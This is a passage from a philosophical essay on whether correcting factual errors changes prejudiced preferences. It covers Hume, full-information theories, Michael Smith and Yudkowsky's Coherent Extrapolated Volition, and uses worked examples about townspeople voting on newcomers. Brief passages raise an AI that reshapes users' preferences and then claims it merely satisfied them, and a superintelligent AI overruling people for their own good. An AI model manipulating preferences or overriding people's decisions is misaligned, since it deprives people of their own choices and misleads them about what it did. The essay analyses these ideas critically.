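| Liam | 1 | 15 | 2 + 12 |
| Mona | −0.2 | 3 | 2 |

Kate doesn't trust the source, so the correction doesn't change her belief. Liam accepts the figure but immediately thinks of another danger, which he puts at 12. Mona never believed the figure of 15 and repeated it only because it sounded respectable. She opposes the newcomers mainly because she wishes them ill. A researcher who looked only at the change in support would treat the three as identical, although Kate and Liam care about the newcomers as much as Ann does.

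Asking more questions afterwards would help to separate them. Kate would still put the harm at about 14. Liam and Mona would both say 2, but Liam would also mention his new worry. (Mona might invent one too, if she felt she needed a fresh excuse.)

Some of the experiments included enough questions to rule out some of these possibilities. People who had debated a conspiracy theory still rated their confidence in it at 67 out of 100, so many of them resembled Kate, and the study doesn't show how they would feel about Jews if they gave up the theory completely. Participants in Grigorieff and colleagues' second experiment still remembered the figures fairly well after four weeks, so failure to learn the facts doesn't explain why their policy views changed so little. Rovelo and colleagues describe shifting goalposts, which suggests that at least some people are like Liam.

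The size of the change also doesn't show whether people share moral criteria. Ben and Carl shifted equally far when they learned the true harm, but only Ben ended up level with Ann. None of these experiments measured how far apart people remain once they agree on the facts, because each corrected only a few beliefs.

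## Whether extrapolated preferences should correct factual errors

Experiments correct a few false beliefs at a time, so philosophers have to imagine what people would want if they had none. Many of them start from David Hume. In *Of the will and direct passions*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume held that a desire can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a false supposition, as when a man longs for a fruit because he wrongly thinks it tastes good, and stops longing for it once he learns what it tastes like. The desire may also be unreasonable because the man chooses means that won't get him what he wants.

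Hume held that a desire involving neither mistake is not contrary to reason, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the whole world over the scratching of his finger. By this test, Ben's opposition to the newcomers is unreasonable because it rests on a false story about the harm they will do. Carl, who gives their welfare a tenth of its full weight, and Greg, who wants them to do badly, could learn every fact and keep their attitudes. Hume couldn't accuse them of a mistake, but he could still condemn them, since he thought moral judgement came from feeling.

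### What a fully informed person would want

People can get what they want and be no better off. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates this with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Full-information theories deal with such cases by identifying a person's good with what she would want if she knew the facts. They are attractive partly because they still tie her good to her own motives. As Loeb (1995) points out in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, if her good had nothing to do with those motives, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it.

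Philosophers have defined extrapolated preferences in several ways. Richard Brandt, the philosopher who had studied the Hopi, proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person thinks repeatedly and vividly about all the relevant information. He expected this to weaken aversions that people had absorbed from their parents or formed from one untypical example. His test is more demanding than the correction experiments, which usually gave people the facts once. Peter Railton suggested asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. An informed traveller doesn't need a map, but would want his lost counterpart to have one. David Lewis asked what people would want to want if they imagined it as fully as possible. His version distinguishes a man who hates foreigners and wishes he didn't from one who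 is content to hate them.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. An informed adviser has to know what each possible life is like from the inside. One example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives are open to her. An adviser who remembers dozens of other lives can't experience hers as she does. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel says that the limitations these theories remove help to shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do".

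In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) raises the related worry that taking in so much information would change someone's personality, and the actual person may have no reason to accept the changed person's judgement. Murphy compares this to a familiar complaint about John Rawls, who based justice on an agreement between imaginary people. Critics asked why such an agreement should bind real ones.

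*Against utilitarianism*, a set of forum notes on Sobel's 1994 paper, raises another objection. Good light helps people see the colours that are already in a painting. But in these theories, nothing is good for a person independently of her desires, so it is unclear what being informed helps her see better. The best answer is that informed desires are about the real option, whereas the woman wants a happy marriage to a man who exists only in her head.

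These objections have little force against correcting Ben, who needs to learn one number and would recognise himself afterwards. They matter much more if the correction includes learning what it is like to be a newcomer. A version of Carl who had felt every newcomer's hardship might well give it full weight, but Carl could reasonably ask why that person's preferences should count as his own.

### Whether informed people would agree

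Ann and Greg could each be fully informed and still want opposite things. The philosopher Michael Smith tried to rule this out in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that a state of affairs is desirable only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond reasoned criticism would want it. He included every possible person because actual people might agree by luck. He expected actual people to agree more as religious thinking declined and critical thinking improved.

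Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concedes that this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises and revise their own moral views until those views are coherent. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who derives morality from principles that people could justify to one another. To say which of them reasoned ideally, Smith would need to know which premises were credible. Testing whether the premises lead to the moral truth would be circular, because he had hoped to establish that there is a moral truth by showing that ideal reasoners agree.

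Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Agents form beliefs and act on them to get what they want, and they can be better or worse at this, just as a parasite can be better or worse at living off its host. The best agents would do what they have reason to do in almost any circumstances. But an agent's later self may undo its plans, and other people may get in its way. This danger is smallest if all agents want everyone to be able to pursue their aims and want not to interfere with one another. Smith concludes that ideal agents have both desires and that anyone who lacks them is open to reasoned criticism.

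If Smith is right, Greg is open to criticism even after he has learned all the facts. But the agreement now comes from a standard for being a good agent rather than from information, and Greg may not care about meeting that standard. He could also point out that other people's restraint protects his plans even if he shows none himself. Smith would reply that an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents. That world is attractive, but it doesn't obviously give Greg a reason to behave as if he lived in it.

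### Fred's two requests

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal that brought these questions into discussions of AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had spent longer growing up together, and were "more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. He expected this first version to be flawed, so the AI was also supposed to work out what procedure people would want in its place.

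He introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A only because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B, so supposing that he knew more is enough to work out what he wants. His request rests on what Hume calls a false supposition, and Ben's case has the same structure.

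In the other example, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines looking into Fred's mind and finding that Fred hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

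More facts about Steve would not lead to that conclusion. If Fred learned that Steve had never hurt anyone, he could find another excuse, as people do according to the justification account of prejudice. Learning about himself might help more, since he would discover that he was about to act for a reason he rejects. But he would then have two conflicting wishes, to see Steve dead and to be free of hatred, and no further fact determines which should take priority. Yudkowsky resolves the conflict by appealing to the person Fred wishes he were.

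He admits that the second step is longer than the first. He measures a step's "distance" by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about the box as soon as someone told him, but he might need a long education before he agreed about Steve.

A more stubborn Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, but would still be indignant on finding box A empty. Yudkowsky calls his volition "muddled", because what he says he wants conflicts with how he would react. Many prejudiced people may be in this position. For example, a man might refuse to read anything favourable about the newcomers, but be ashamed to find he had turned away harmless families. Anyone trying to carry out his wishes would have conflicting instructions.

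Yudkowsky does not promise that the outcome would be kind. He calls it "a real possibility" that only a fifth of humanity cares about kindness even after extrapolation, and that the rest might agree to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He doubts that most people lack any wish to be better, but he calls his own grounds for this "worthless reasoning". He still refuses to write a list of rights into the design, because he expects that if he chose ten, he would get at least three wrong. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge" who could look at the result and switch the system off.

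### Being wrong about one's own values

Extrapolation assumes that people can be mistaken about what they value. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* defends this assumption with the example of Bob and Sally, who disagree about abortion. Bob's morality is like a short computer program with a very long output. Bob has never seen the whole output, so he can be wrong about what it contains, and Sally can tell him he is wrong.

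Bob's possible errors call for different remedies. He could correct a false belief about fetuses just by knowing more, but to clear up his confusion about consciousness he would also need to think better. The remedy for the lingering effect of his upbringing depends on which influences he wants to be moved by, much as it did for Fred. Bob may also believe that God's word settles what is right. Yudkowsky thinks this belief is false, and says that such a mistake can add any number of rules to a person's morality at once.

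The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that some people could not revise certain beliefs without brain surgery. If Bob's morality is whatever he would accept after hearing the facts and arguments, he can't be wrong about any moral belief he is too stubborn to give up. Chappell thinks morality consists of standards that all fully reasonable agents share, so he would say that Bob is still mistaken. That answer requires the kind of agreement Smith has had much trouble establishing.

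An exchange between two commenters illustrates the kind of disagreement that facts would not settle. One avoided steak because cows might feel pain and fear death, and asked whether brain scans or experiments on cattle could bring people to agree about eating them. The other said no. He accepted the facts about cows and still thought eating steak was a good idea.

### Whether reflection settles values or replaces them

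Phil Goetz's essay *Value evolution* argues against the hope that people's values would stabilize if they reflected for long enough. He argues that societies adopt new values when doing so benefits the powerful. On his account, the northern United States turned against slavery because its climate and industry made slaves unprofitable, and Christianity's command to love one's enemies left Western ethics less consistent than it had been in Homer's time. He thinks cultural change has mostly accelerated, so he sees no sign of an approaching equilibrium.

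Commenters found the history careless. Most tropical colonies in the Americas abolished slavery before the United States did, although their growing seasons were long, and many leading abolitionists in the English-speaking world were Quakers and evangelicals. Another commenter objected that CEV takes the values people have now and adjusts them only as those people would want, so it isn't a forecast of future values. That is a fair reply to the historical argument, since a society that changes its values for profit hasn't reflected on them. But it doesn't answer one of Goetz's points. Someone who keeps learning keeps meeting possibilities he has never had to judge, and nobody has shown that his judgements would converge.

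Alexander Kruel's *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a different objection, that learning may replace a person's values instead of revealing them. A hunter-gatherer wants to kill plenty of game and become chief. With another education, the same man might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about abstract puzzles. Kruel denies that the hunter "really" wants to do mathematics and just doesn't know it. In his view, someone who studied ethics while trying to become a better hunter could lose most of his original aim and end up wanting to abolish poverty in a distant country.

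One reply is that CEV asks the educated man what his earlier self should want, rather than what he wants for himself now, just as people recommend films they don't plan to watch again. This is Railton's approach, and it handles cases in which knowledge merely makes an activity pointless. It doesn't help if the adviser has new basic values, because his advice will reflect them. Another commenter thought Kruel had mistaken means for ends, since hunting and publishing theorems can both be ways to win status. That may be true of the hunter, but it is less plausible for the girl who began sharing her toys to please her father and came to enjoy sharing for its own sake.

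### What a slave owner would want

In online arguments about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), people have used slave owners as a test case. One participant claimed that if a slave owner's extrapolated volition were still racist, then either the facts justify racism or slave owners' basic norms of reasoning were radically different from ours. Another argued that American slavery depended on false beliefs. He said there must be a reason its defenders filled long books with bad arguments about Black people, and he thought slavery would have ended quickly if everyone had seen through them.

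His opponents answered that slavery only required that white people care little about Black people. Bad arguments prove little, because both sides in any political fight produce them. The first participant's two options also leave out a third, that a slave owner could know the facts and reason as well as anyone but give other people's suffering little weight.

Some secessionists wrote as if they valued the hierarchy itself. One called a white man's colour "a title of nobility" and told white Southerners who owned no slaves that abolition would take this privilege from them. A commissioner from Mississippi said the state would rather see its people die than live as the equals of Black people. These appeals also contained threats and false predictions, and the men who made them were trying to win support for secession, so the appeals are better evidence of what these men thought would move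 an audience than of anyone's basic values. Still, if the audience did enjoy its rank, it was right to think emancipation would take some of it away.

Nobody can run the extrapolation, so each side is guessing. The most cautious participant didn't expect support for slavery to survive the extrapolation, because the arguments for slavery were so poor, but wouldn't have been very surprised if it had.

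Defenders of extrapolation tend to overlook that false beliefs can also support concern for others, so correcting errors has no general tendency to favour the out-group. Someone may care about strangers because he thinks that all human beings are children of the same God, and care less if he loses his faith. Ordinary errors can have the same effect. Suppose Nora, like Carl, gives the newcomers' welfare a weight of 0.1. She knows the harm to the town is 2, but she thinks the newcomers would gain 30 from settling there, when they would gain 10. Her score is 0.1 × 30 − 2 = +1, and she votes to admit them. Correcting her error lowers the score to 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and she changes her vote.

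### Four opponents of the newcomers

Four residents believe that the newcomers will do 15 points of harm, but the true figure is 2. All four know that the newcomers would gain 10. Ben, Greg and Carl are as before. Paul hates the newcomers as much as Greg does, but he is ashamed of it and wishes he cared about them as Ann does. The last column shows the results when each man has also become the person he wishes he were.

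| | Weight on newcomers' welfare | Score now | Score when he knows the true harm | Score when he also becomes who he wishes he were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, misinformed | 1 | −5 | +8 | +8 |
| Paul, hostile but ashamed of it | −0.5 | −20 | −7 | +8 |
| Greg, hostile and content to be | −0.5 | −20 | −7 | −7 |
| Carl, narrow in his concern | 0.1 | −14 | −1 | −1 |

All four scores rise by 13 when the men learn the facts, but only Ben changes sides. Paul changes sides at the next step, but only because he wants to care about the newcomers. If he merely wanted to stop hating them, his weight would rise to zero and his score to −2, so he would still vote against them, though without ill will. Greg resembles Hare's fanatic but is less extreme. He knows what he is like, approves of it, and has no wish to be better. Carl stays at −1 as long as he is satisfied with how little he cares, but he might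 not be satisfied if he looked into why he cares so little.

Correcting the facts is justified in all four cases. Each man wants his vote to achieve something, and a vote based on the wrong figure is like asking for box A. But this justifies correcting errors for the sake of the person who holds them, and it doesn't guarantee the newcomers anything. If most of the town were like Greg, an accurate extrapolation of its wishes would keep the newcomers out. Only the wishes of people elsewhere, or a rule protecting newcomers regardless of what the town wanted, would let them in.

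Whether the weights are innate or learned makes no direct difference. Paul disowns his hatred, so it would disappear at the last step whether he was born with it or learned it from his uncle, while Greg's would remain in either case.

The origin of a value can matter indirectly. If Carl discovers that he learned his indifference to foreigners from his parents' unease around them, he may decide that this is a poor reason to give foreigners little weight and disown the indifference, as Bob disowned his upbringing. He could react the same way to learning that evolution had given him a loyalty to his own side, or he could be unmoved by both discoveries. If all humans shared the same innate basic values, their extrapolated wishes would be more likely to agree, but the argument for psychological unity applies to complex psychological machinery and doesn't establish how much weight each person gives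 a value.

### Who supplies the facts, and in what order

Fred's case is easy because the storyteller knows where the diamond is. In a real dispute, somebody has to decide which beliefs are errors. Officials correcting beliefs about race in the American South in 1851 might have consulted Samuel Cartwright, a physician who thought that a disease made enslaved people run away. Many disputed claims also mix facts with moral judgements, so whoever rules on them can present values as facts.

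One way to reduce the need for a certifier is to reward people for informing themselves. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) examines when researchers can recover what people would choose if they could learn about their options without effort or expense. The results vary by application and include an impossibility as well as some successes. The paper proposes adding bets to ordinary bidding and voting methods, which in theory makes them more reliable when information is hard to get. Nobody has yet tested these methods on real people. They would also do little for a voter like Greg, who is already well informed.

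The order in which people learn things may matter too. Suppose Carl first hears how small the harm is, then makes friends with a newcomer, and his weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3. When he later reads about a theft by another newcomer, he treats it as one man's crime. His score is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = +1. If he reads about the theft first, he may keep his distance, never make that friend and stay at −1, even if he eventually learns all the same facts. An AI could try to give him all the facts at once, but no human takes in information that way, so we might learn little about Carl from the result.

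Yudkowsky accepts that different possible future versions of Fred would reach different conclusions, and that something as small as a bird singing outside the programmers' window could affect the outcome. He calls this unpredictability "spread". Where it is large, he wants the AI to leave the decision open. He also wants the AI to require much less certainty to prevent something people would regret than to impose something they can't yet understand.

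The remaining worry is paternalism. Yudkowsky says people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. So Ann may tell Ben the true figure, but she may not cast his vote for him if he refuses to believe it. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a superintelligent AI. He thinks a powerful genie that warned Fred and then carried out a fatal wish would be hardly better than a murderer. This exception assumes the AI is much more reliable than Ann, and somebody would have to establish that before trusting it to overrule Ben.

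An AI could also make people agree with its extrapolation by changing their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system, so satisfying those preferences can't show whether the system respected or shaped them. A chatbot that talked Greg out of his hostility could then say it had only done what he wanted.

### Idealised preferences in recent AI research

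Developers often train AI models on preferences that nobody has idealised. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the assumption that such preferences adequately represent human values, and observes that current methods treat them as uniform and fixed. A model trained on the town's votes would learn that Ben opposes the newcomers, but not that he would welcome them if he knew the true harm.

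Some researchers want to correct preferences without fully extrapolating them. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses the example of transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers pie to cake and cake to ice cream should prefer pie to ice cream. People often accept this principle but violate it. An AI that copied their choices would copy these oversights too, so the paper recommends building the principle into the AI from the start. This is a modest version of Yudkowsky's condition that people think faster, and most people would probably welcome it. But Greg's preferences can be transitive already, so this correction wouldn't affect him.

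*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not override. It argues that "if we knew more" already implies accuracy, and that we can check accuracy today, unlike the result of an extrapolation. This is a sensible way to secure the least controversial part of CEV. But the paper describes these standards as means to almost any goal, so they don't determine whose welfare counts. An accurate, honest and law-abiding AI could still help Greg's town keep the newcomers out if the law allowed it.

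Others doubt that there is a single result to extrapolate. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and rejects the idea that humanity shares a hidden goal. On this view, people instead have the detailed and particular morality of their own culture.

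That paper reads Yudkowsky as telling a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share one extrapolated volition. His own claim is weaker. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of making a mistake, and asks what advice they would give an atheist building the same machine. They and the atheist agree that the machine should extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. The programmers expect this to lead everyone to Islam, while Yudkowsky suspects that everyone will end up an atheist. He says he doesn't know whether careful projects like these would have anything left to fight over.
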